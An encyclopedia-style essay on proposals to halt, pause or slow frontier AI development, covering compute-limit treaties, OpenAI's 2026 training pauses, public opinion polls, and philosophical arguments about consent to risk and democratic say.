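# Should AI development be slowed or stopped because the public opposes it? Popular opposition, fatalism and the claim that "hope is a prison"

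## What it means to halt, pause or slow AI development

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as writing, programming or translating. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, make the most capable AI and keep improving it. Pollsters in several countries find that many people, in some cases most, think this is going too fast. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to slow or stop the work. Opponents reply that delay would do more harm than good, or that nobody could bring it about. A few people go further and argue that the technology is coming whatever anyone does, so it is better to stop hoping otherwise.

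Much of the disagreement is about what the words mean. "Stop AI" can mean shutting down every chatbot or delaying one company's project by two weeks, and a decisive objection to the first may not apply to the second.

### The systems and their ingredients

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work, though others define it differently. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI on ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and speed. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI has since built stronger models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets the bar higher, at a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans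 can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both of these definitions, partly on the ground that human thinking is not itself general.

Anyone who wants to write AGI into a law has to choose a definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that under the well-educated-adult test, a system must match such an adult across the whole range of abilities, so one that excels at mathematics but cannot retain what it learned yesterday does not count. A ban on "AGI" would take effect at a different moment under each definition, which is one reason people who draft restrictions tend to regulate computing power instead.

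Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, expect AGI to come first, and fear that an AGI able to do AI research could produce superintelligence within months or a few years (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

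To build an advanced AI model, a developer needs thousands of specialised chips, data centres to house and power them, people with rare skills, and a lot of money. The chips carry out training, the process that adjusts the hundreds of billions or trillions of internal numbers, called weights, that determine a model's behaviour. Engineers measure training in FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s, a standard AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, ten thousand would cost more than $300 million, excluding buildings and electricity. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), though one developer finished a smaller project in about four. Scher and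 colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

After training a model, the developer can run it (inference) and offer it to customers (deployment). A halt, pause or slowdown can apply to research into better methods, training new models, deploying finished ones, or building data centres. Most proposals cover only some of these.

### Kinds of restraint

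A halt stops a defined kind of AI development and sets no end date. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for one. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. It would also restrict research that advances general AI capabilities. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep making specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Data centres would stay open, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. The suggested conditions for ending the halt include a years-long record of solved problems in alignment research (the work of making AI systems act as people intend), and meeting them could take decades.

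The treaty would not halt AI development without its restriction on research, which is the part scientists are likely to resent most. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run limited to *C* FLOP would achieve after *t* years what had needed *C* × 3ᵗ FLOP at the start, which is nine times as much after two years and 27 times as much after three. For this reason, Finke concludes that a limit on computing power alone would not pause AI development, even if it were set below what companies commonly use.

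Such a limit would produce a slowdown, in which development continues at a deliberately lower pace. In Finke's version, the signatory states would set the limit and raise it in steps as they grew more confident. The slowdown would end once the limit was too high to restrict anyone.

A pause stops development for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. The open letter of March 2023, which *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* reproduces, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* quotes the letter's call for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that developers themselves stop and later resume according to the results of tests on their models. In a far more ambitious scenario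 called Plan A, the United States and China freeze frontier AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. Safety research continues during the freeze. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) stresses that computing power also keeps growing, so more of it would be available when development restarted than when it stopped.

A prohibition until conditions are met resembles a pause that ends on a condition. But a pause interrupts work that is under way and expected to resume, whereas a conditional prohibition forbids building something that does not yet exist until its would-be builders show that the conditions hold. The best-known example is a statement of late 2025, whose text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It would forbid the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement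 that developers will do it safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify which experiments would have to stop or which authority would stop them. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as one way to supply those details, so a single plan can be a halt because of how long it lasts and also a conditional prohibition because of its terms.

Most plans are vaguest about how the restrictions would end. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear arms, warships, germ weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set criteria for its own complete termination; they mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the interval preparing to leap ahead. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments would have to hand a very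 important decision to people they do not control. A run of years without accidents is weak evidence of safety, since the accidents that matter would come from the systems that the agreement had prevented from being built. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new body would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

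### A company that stops training and keeps selling

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and its scores are used to adjust its weights. The suspension lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company did this because its AI agents had been involved in a security incident at another company, Hugging Face, and because its next model, Astra, might have a critical level of skill at cyberattack. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while continuing smaller ones. The announcement placed no limit on the models that customers were already using.

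OpenAI paused some runs for two weeks. It also paused its largest run, and that pause was to last until OpenAI had more evidence that the model would behave as intended. For the company as a whole, this was a slowdown, and OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in TIME, accurately used both terms, with "slowing down" in the headline and "paused" in the line beneath it.

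OpenAI's training pause was neither a halt nor a slowdown for the industry. In the same month Anthropic, its closest rival, said that its most capable models would need no pause so long as it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also kept building, and its newsletter *Pacing our model development* reported that it had joined a data-centre project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio. A company that pauses training but keeps building has more computing power for its next run than it had for its last. OpenAI paused training again in September, for 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and restarted once it had added safeguards.

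A restraint on AI development can be severe even if companies keep selling their old models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that even under the full treaty halt, companies that had to give up frontier research could still serve the models they had. They could do so only if those models were safe enough to run. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that if someone had already created a catastrophically dangerous system, governments would have to monitor the running of models as well as their training, down to small clusters of chips. A late halt would therefore have to cover much more ordinary computing than an early one.

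Restrictions can also apply only to deployment. Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported. Such an order withdraws a finished product but need not delay the next one. A pause in training does nothing for someone who dislikes chatbots in her children's school, and withdrawing a product does little for someone who fears superintelligence if the company keeps training its successor.

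### The argument for slowing AI

Popular opposition is the public's stated or acted-on wish that AI development be slower, limited or stopped. The argument that starts from it has four premises:

1. The public opposes the present pace of AI development.
2. Such opposition is a reason for policy.
3. Slowing would do more good than harm.
4. Slowing is possible.

Therefore AI development should be slowed.

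The first two premises together give a democratic reason to slow AI development, because the people who will live with the results object to how it is being done. The third gives a reason based on consequences, which, if it holds, would hold even where the public was indifferent. Scher and colleagues argue almost entirely from consequences; in their view even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. The statement of late 2025 would keep superintelligence prohibited until the public accepted it, even if scientists agreed it was safe. One signatory explains in *The perpetual technological cage* that public acceptance matters because, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not everyone would share the gains. The fourth premise gives no reason to slow development, but the argument needs it because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

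People who disagree about AI often disagree about only one of these premises. The American think tank Brookings published an objection to the third, arguing that a government moratorium would delay the benefits of AI, though the same piece accepts that individual companies may choose their own pace. Finke reports that in early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that they would favour slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, so they tend to accept the third premise and hesitate over the fourth. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the leading American developers as being in a similar situation, with none in a position to slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of such companies have asked the US government to help develop the means of setting a common pace. Their letter calls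 for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and is best read as an attempt to make the fourth premise true.

That premise also obscures the difference between what inspectors and engineers could do and what governments are willing to do. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in 2025, when they wrote, but they concede that the political will did not exist.

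The third and fourth premises are in tension, which causes much of the later dispute. A slowdown by one company or one country is the easiest to arrange but may achieve the least. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A slowdown that binds every serious competitor could achieve far more but is much harder to arrange. A defender of the argument has to name a single measure that is both worthwhile and achievable.

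The first two premises must also use "slowed" in the same sense as the rest of the argument, or the conclusion does not follow. A person who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast has not thereby endorsed a treaty that might last for decades. OpenAI's two weeks without reinforcement learning prove that a company can stop a training run, but they do not prove that two rival powers can stop all of them.

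People who hold that "hope is a prison" dispute the fourth premise. They accept the inevitability claim, that AGI will be built whatever any person, company or government does. They can therefore grant that the public is opposed, that its opposition should count, and that a slower pace would be better for everyone, and still reject the conclusion. They also advise giving up hope of changing AGI's arrival or outcome, because they think this hope confines the person who holds it. That advice needs separate support, since a person could think a slowdown impossible and still have good reason to hope and work for a better result once AGI exists.

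## What the public says it wants

The argument for slowing AI starts from the claim that the public opposes the present pace, which pollsters can check. Most Americans say AI is developing too fast. Fewer choose a pause when a pollster presents the benefits of continuing as the alternative, and very few want AI stopped altogether.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. AP reported in the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*) that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. She also writes that 70% of people under 30 think the technology "should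 be slowed", but their answer was that it is developing too fast, which doesn't necessarily mean they want it slowed. Someone who thinks schools can't keep up with AI, for example, may want the schools to adapt faster.

From 16 to 18 September, YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults for CBS News. Most worried that AI would harm people, though they also thought it could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Very few wanted to stop it completely, and more wanted to slow it down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

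From 13 to 15 September, the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain for the news outlet Politico. Respondents could say that AI is already good enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because it offers significant benefits. Depending on the country, between 45.1% and 50.8% chose the pause and between 30.6% and 39.8% chose to continue, according to a Ukrainian article, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The Romanian news site Digi24 called this a majority for a pause. A Greek article on topontiki.gr, *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), more accurately called it a plurality, meaning the largest group but not necessarily more than half. Even in Britain, where support for a pause was highest, the true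 figure could be below half, because the margin of error is 2.2 points.

These polls followed a summer of alarming news, including the Hugging Face incident, but most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) recorded 71% in early May. In 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 Americans about the speed of AI development in a poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% wanted to slow it down and 8% to speed it up. The polls used different wording and samples, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

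The polls are much less clear about who holds this opinion most strongly. The gap between the parties was 22 points in the AP-NORC poll but only 5 in a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, in which 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax in September, according to Digi24, and this may have changed some Republicans' views. The pollsters' methods could also explain the difference. The two polls conflict on age as well. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, while YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think the pace about right.

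### Too fast, pause or stop

Saying that AI development is too fast requires nothing of a respondent, but the opinion seems about as common when people can decline to give one. Pew recorded 16% of its respondents as not sure, while 99% of the AP-NORC sample chose one of the three answers on pace. Almost the same share in each poll said that AI was moving too fast. Most of the undecided would probably otherwise have called the pace about right or too slow.

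Support for a pause depends heavily on what alternative the poll offers. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, is based on a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute had published the 2023 open letter, so it had an interest in the result. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that collects such polls, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. This is well above the figures in the Politico poll, where choosing a pause meant giving up significant benefits. A pause "until proven safe" sounds like ordinary prudence, and respondents who reject it may feel they are asking for unsafe AI.

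The institute's survey also asked about "expert-level AI". Only 5% wanted developers to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, while 17% said that nobody should ever build expert-level AI and another 40% wanted a halt until its makers could show it to be safe and controllable. Public Citizen adds the last two groups and correctly reports that 57% reject such AI under current conditions, but seven in ten of that 57% would drop their objection if it were shown to be safe and controllable. People may be stricter about superintelligence. In a September 2023 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,118 Americans, 63% of voters said that regulation should aim to prevent it, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

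Some poll questions are worded so that most people will choose the same answer. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) reported a 2025 Axios Harris poll in which 77% said that businesses should get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid progress despite the errors, which hardly anyone favours. With different wording, the majority can disappear. When CBS News (2025) asked in December 2025 whether the Trump administration was focusing too much on promoting AI development, 45% said too much, 43% the right amount and 12% not enough. So 55% of Americans did not think their government was promoting AI too much, two months before 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly.

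As news outlets report the question, Politico did not specify who would pause, for how long, or whether the pause would apply to training new models or to selling them. Some respondents who chose a pause may have pictured a few months' halt at OpenAI and others a treaty, so a government that wanted to act on the result would have to guess which kind of pause they supported.

### When the question mentions China

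In several polls, the public has usually rejected a common argument for fast AI development, that China will win if America slows down. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach that manages the risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In its September 2023 poll, the AI Policy Institute phrased the "better us than China" argument in five ways, and Vox reports that most respondents rejected it each time.

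These results are weaker than they look, because the poll questions often give people other reasons to choose the careful option. Public Citizen (2026) cites another AI Policy Institute poll, from July 2024, in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful, controlled approach" to being first to get extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter who fears China could choose it for that reason.

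Most Americans told CBS that their country must develop AI faster than China, and many of them also wanted AI to slow down. These views are compatible if everyone slows down and America stays ahead, but people have to choose between them if China will not slow down. Politico's pollsters came closer to asking people to make that choice. In Canada and Britain, 53% would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety, according to Digi24, while nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Canadians and Britons have less of a lead to lose, so their answers are weak evidence of what Americans would give up.

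These figures don't show how much mentioning China changes people's answers, because the polls also differ in date, sample and much else. A clean test would put two versions of one question to random halves of the same sample. No poll can settle whether the race with China defeats the case for a pause.

### Opinion outside North America and Western Europe

The polls on the pace of AI development and on pausing it covered only North America and Western Europe, so they left out India and China, the world's two most populous countries.

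Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), based on its *Global Attitudes* survey, covers 25 countries, but not China. It draws on interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, some of them face to face in India, Indonesia and Brazil. According to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*, in no country were more than 30% of adults more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, and concern was most common in the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil. Brazil's place on that list is a reason to doubt any simple division between a worried West and an enthusiastic rest of the world. But Pew asked about concern and excitement, and people can be more concerned than excited about something, such as surgery, without wanting less of it.

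Many respondents in poorer countries were also judging something they had barely heard of. About half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, while in two of the poorer countries only 14% and 12% had. That autumn, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries, including India and Brazil, in an online survey commissioned by Google. The survey excluded people without an internet connection, and so probably many of those who know least about AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, which reviews mostly American and European surveys, warns against generalising from them. There is good evidence about what Americans think of the pace of AI, some about five other Western countries, and too little to say that humanity wants AI slowed.

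### Jobs, control, data centres and children

People want AI slowed for different reasons, but jobs are the most widespread worry, or close to it. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Voters asked to choose lean towards the economic worry over the fear that AI will escape human control, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In CBS News (2026)'s poll of May 2026, 78% said that AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and 78% said that the companies were trying to give themselves more power. A pause in training new models would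 only partly address the worry about jobs, since companies could go on replacing workers with the models they already have.

Fear of losing control is also common, though its depth is hard to judge. In the six countries Politico polled, between 55% and 65% of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and on average 12% agreed that it almost certainly would. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or nonexistent. As *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* points out, these numbers measure public fear and are not a scientific estimate of the danger. People CBS surveyed in September were more worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI doing so on its own.

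People oppose data centres for many reasons besides distrust of AI. In August 2026 a team of academic survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about building data centres in their communities. Their article for Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), reports that 65% were against it, including 52% of Republicans. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and the industry. For many of the others, moving the building to another county would solve much of the problem. Still, views on AI and on data centres are related. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre near them, while those who expected AI to help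 society were more open to one.

Concern for children is clearer in interviews than in poll percentages. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told AP that the country had to protect children, teenagers and privacy. The closest survey findings are about learning and relationships. Quinnipiac University found that more Americans now expect AI to do harm than good in education, and Pew Research Center (2025) found that far more expect it to worsen than to improve people's ability to think creatively and form meaningful relationships.

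### How much people know and how much they care

Fewer than half of Americans claim to know much about AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March 2026 that 14% said they knew a great deal, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything. The top two answers had totalled 47% a year earlier, so people felt no better informed after a year of constant news about AI. In Europe, many people have yet to take a side. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports that between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Politico's pollsters asked people in Germany and France to choose between a pause and carrying on, and some respondents probably formed their opinions on the spot.

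A person can judge that she doesn't want strangers to gamble with her job without understanding how engineers train a model, so her opinion still has value. But it is better evidence of what she wants protected than of which policy would protect it.

Pollsters also get contradictory results about how strongly people feel. In December 2025, 63% of voters told Fox they were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the share who say AI makes them feel worried had fallen over three years, to around 4 in 10. People may also think about their worries less often than their answers to pollsters suggest. When Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, 72% said that worry about AI affected their daily lives little or not at all.

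Most voters call AI regulation urgent. In May 2026, 40% told Fox that it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address it, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But when pollsters ask about one issue at a time, people can call every issue urgent. When NBC News asked in October 2026 for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3% named AI data centres (Reason, 2026, *It was a data center election after all*). In exit polls at the November midterm elections, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

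More than half of those voters did call data centres a major factor in their vote, and Reason takes this as proof that the issue mattered after all. But voters applied that description freely. Roughly 9 in 10 said government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the cost of living was. Reason also argues that voters object to data centres mainly because they could raise electricity prices, so some of the anger about them was counted as anger about the cost of living. The August survey gives this little support, since only 10% of its respondents mentioned utility bills. In that survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats even after allowing for party, ideology and demographic differences, but this correlation does not establish that the issue changed anybody's vote.

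Even voters who care about AI have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. A large majority wants AI development to go slower, but no majority agrees on who should oversee it. In the Fox poll of December 2025, 28% of voters chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

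### Using AI while wanting it slowed

Americans are using AI more even as they tell pollsters that it is moving too fast. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share never using it fell from 51% to 38%. A sceptic could say this behaviour shows that people really do want AI.

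Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that people are afraid of AI because most have heard frightening stories about it but not yet felt its benefits. In every country in Politico's poll except Spain, at least a third of respondents had used AI rarely or never. If Chilson is right, opposition should shrink as use grows.

Heavy users of AI are less pessimistic about it than people who don't use it, which gives him some support. In early 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 Americans what effect AI would have on the country. Among people who did not use it, 11% expected a positive effect and 46% a negative one, compared with 23% and 34% among heavy users. But heavy users were still pessimistic on balance. Use may also not have caused the difference, since people who already like AI are more likely to use it heavily.

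Differences between age groups and trends over time count against Chilson. Voters under 30 are three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, according to Fox News. But in the Annenberg survey, 9% of adults under 30 expected a positive effect and 53% a negative one, compared with 21% and 32% of those over 65. Gallup (2026) found that Americans as a whole became less favourable towards AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes, with the sharpest change among young adults. Chilson could still be right about the long run, but so far the fear has not gone away as more people have used AI.

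The sceptic's objection fails because people can use existing AI products and still want the development of new ones slowed. When OpenAI suspended training in August, its customers kept their chatbots. About half of respondents to Politico's poll chose the answer that AI is good enough now and should pause there. Stewart, the teacher in Utah, regularly uses AI to write assignments and also wants the government to regulate the companies that make it.

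People may also use a tool because others do. In the September CBS survey, more workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder, although they tended to think it would reduce the number of jobs overall. A worker who believes both has good reason to use AI at work. If she refused, she would fall behind her colleagues and AI would develop at the same speed. Her subscription does help pay for the next model, which creates some tension in her position, but cancelling it wouldn't slow any company the way a law could slow all of them at once.

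Heavy use is better evidence against more sweeping claims. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day cannot easily argue that AI is useless, or that companies should withdraw the models they already sell. She may also have more to lose from a slowdown than someone who never uses AI, if the next model would serve her better. A pollster could measure how strongly she objects to the pace of development by asking how many years she would wait for that model.

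## Whether public opposition is a reason to stop

Even if most people in a country want AI slowed, and would still want that after thinking about what they might lose, their government might be right to ignore them, since majorities sometimes want foolish or cruel things. Anyone who argues from popular opposition therefore has to explain why it should count. One explanation is that AI developers put people in danger without their agreement, and another is that people should share in decisions that affect them. A third treats opposition as evidence of harm, since something so many people object to may well be harming them.

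### Consent to risk

A taxi driver reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it. He would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this driver with the head of an AI company who is deciding whether to release a more powerful model. The driver at least asks his passengers. The argument behind the comparison runs as follows:

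1. Nobody may impose a grave risk on others without their agreement.
2. Companies that develop frontier models impose a grave risk on everyone.
3. Most people have not agreed to that risk.

Therefore the companies may not continue unless people agree.

Someone who thinks AI is harmless will reject the second premise. Häggström puts the risk of extinction well into double-digit percentages, but the argument would hold at a much lower risk. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a risk of up to 2%, because AI might save humanity from other disasters. Häggström warns against accepting that much risk for each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving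 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

Polls bear only on the third premise, and strictly speaking the argument doesn't need them, since people who have never heard of AI haven't agreed to its risks either. Opposition matters because it counters the claim that the public has tacitly agreed, for example by using chatbots. Paris (2026), in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, urges readers to say no to the technology, but people who give up chatbots are still exposed to the risks of the next model. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, similarly distinguishes dangers that people mostly choose for themselves, such as a fatty diet, from those that a society imposes on its members.

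The first premise is the weak one, because almost everything people do imposes some risk on others. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the examples of a driver whose brakes may fail and an electrical appliance that may start a fire. Requiring everyone to agree to every risk would create what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "a society of stalemates", in which any resident could forbid everyone else to drive through town.

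*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two of the several repairs philosophers have tried. The first gives people a right only against risks above some threshold. The American philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that people who believe stealing a penny violates someone's rights set no minimum for harms that are certain, so they have no clear reason to set one for harms that are only possible. The second repair lets people infringe the right in some circumstances, for instance if they compensate those they harm. That works for a car accident, but after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

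The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a better repair, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that keeps what is plausible in the first premise without forbidding anyone to drive. Each person has a right not to be put at risk, but others may override it as part of a fair exchange. You and I may drive near each other's houses, for example, because each of us accepts the same risk from the other. More generally, others may expose a person to a risk if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Ordinary people impose no comparable risk on AI companies, so the companies have to offer something else in return, such as new medicines or cheaper goods. They also have to show that the exchange is a good one for the people exposed, including those who expect to lose their jobs.

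Häggström accepts that a universal veto is unworkable. In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment, but if each citizen could veto a railway, nobody would have built one. He asks instead for the collective consent of a well-informed electorate, in elections where the risks of AI are a central issue, so the workable form of the argument from consent leads to an argument about democracy.

### A share in the decision

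A Roman legal maxim holds that what touches all must be approved by all. Its modern descendant is the all-affected principle, which Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, state as the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Applied to AI, it gives this argument:

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it.
2. Decisions about whether and how fast to build AGI affect everyone.
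3. A few companies make those decisions, and the public has little influence over them.

Therefore the public should have more influence.

The argument's conclusion is about who decides, not what they should decide. If the public had a real say and chose to develop AI at full speed, that would fully meet its standard. The argument supports slowing AI only when combined with evidence that the public would choose to slow it. Influence also doesn't have to mean a vote on every training run. Fung and Gray count speaking at a public hearing as influence, and even requiring decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people.

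Some people in the industry take this argument seriously. Vox quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asking how much permission AI developers need from society "before irrevocably changing society". The printing press and the telegraph are weak precedents for going ahead without permission, even if the world is better off because their inventors asked nobody. Neither invention threatened to kill everyone, and it would have been hard to consult the public before mass communication existed. *The Right to AI* (2025) bases its case for public participation on more ordinary effects, such as AI's influence on who gets a loan or a university place.

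Several philosophers reject the all-affected principle. A new bakery affects the baker across the street, but he has no right to a say in whether it opens. According to *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, arguments from the principle do not make clear what is wrong with being affected. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* considers possible justifications, including fairness and equal relations between people, and finds each of them deficient. Defenders can adopt a narrower principle, such as the one in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, which ties the right to a say to people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. The rival baker probably has no claim under that version, but people whose occupation may disappear still do, as does everyone if AGI could kill them.

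#### Voters who know little

Most Americans do not claim to know much about AI, but that alone does not entitle experts to overrule them. Knowing about bridges, for example, does not entitle an expert to decide what risk of collapse other people must accept. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites two philosophers on this point. Viehoff holds that one can deny experts the authority to rule without doubting that they know more. Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise, and that a government of experts would fail to do this however well it governed.

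These replies support the public's right to decide which dangers it will tolerate, but they do not show that the public would know where a treaty should set the limit on computing power.

#### Patients and other minorities

A majority that slows AI might also delay a treatment that would have saved someone's life. Robert Edwards, the British physiologist who helped to develop in vitro fertilisation (IVF), complained of a similar injustice in 1971. According to *Sir Robert Edwards (1925–2013)*, he wrote that people who cited overpopulation against his work were being unfair to the "underprivileged minority" who could not have children.

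Defenders of democracy have two answers. The first is to give more influence to people with more at stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that weights each person's vote by how much the decision affects her. A dying patient would have more say over medical research than a healthy taxpayer. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* treats this unequal weighting as a problem for the principle, because if people's interests entitle them to vote, it is hard to explain why their votes should be equal. And if AI could kill everyone, the patient's extra weight largely disappears, because everyone else's life is at stake too.

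The second answer is that individuals have rights that no majority may override. A patient's right to treatment is a strong reason to exempt medical AI from any restraint wherever that is safe. But it is hard to believe that she has a right to a faster cure if finding it exposes billions of other people to a serious risk of death. How much a delay would harm patients is a separate question.

#### Foreigners and future people

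The American political theorist Robert Dahl, who gave the all-affected principle its modern form, saw that it could give people a say in other countries' decisions. Fung and Gray repeat his story of a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to participate in American elections because the results affected them so much. An American majority that slows AI also makes a choice for Nigerians and Indonesians, who may want the benefits more than Americans do and fear the dangers less.

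But if American voters lack the authority to slow AI on the world's behalf, a company in San Francisco has even less authority to speed it up. Most people accept that a government may restrict dangerous work on its own territory without asking foreigners who would have bought the product. The objection is a good reason to consult other countries, but it gives little support for leaving the decision to the companies.

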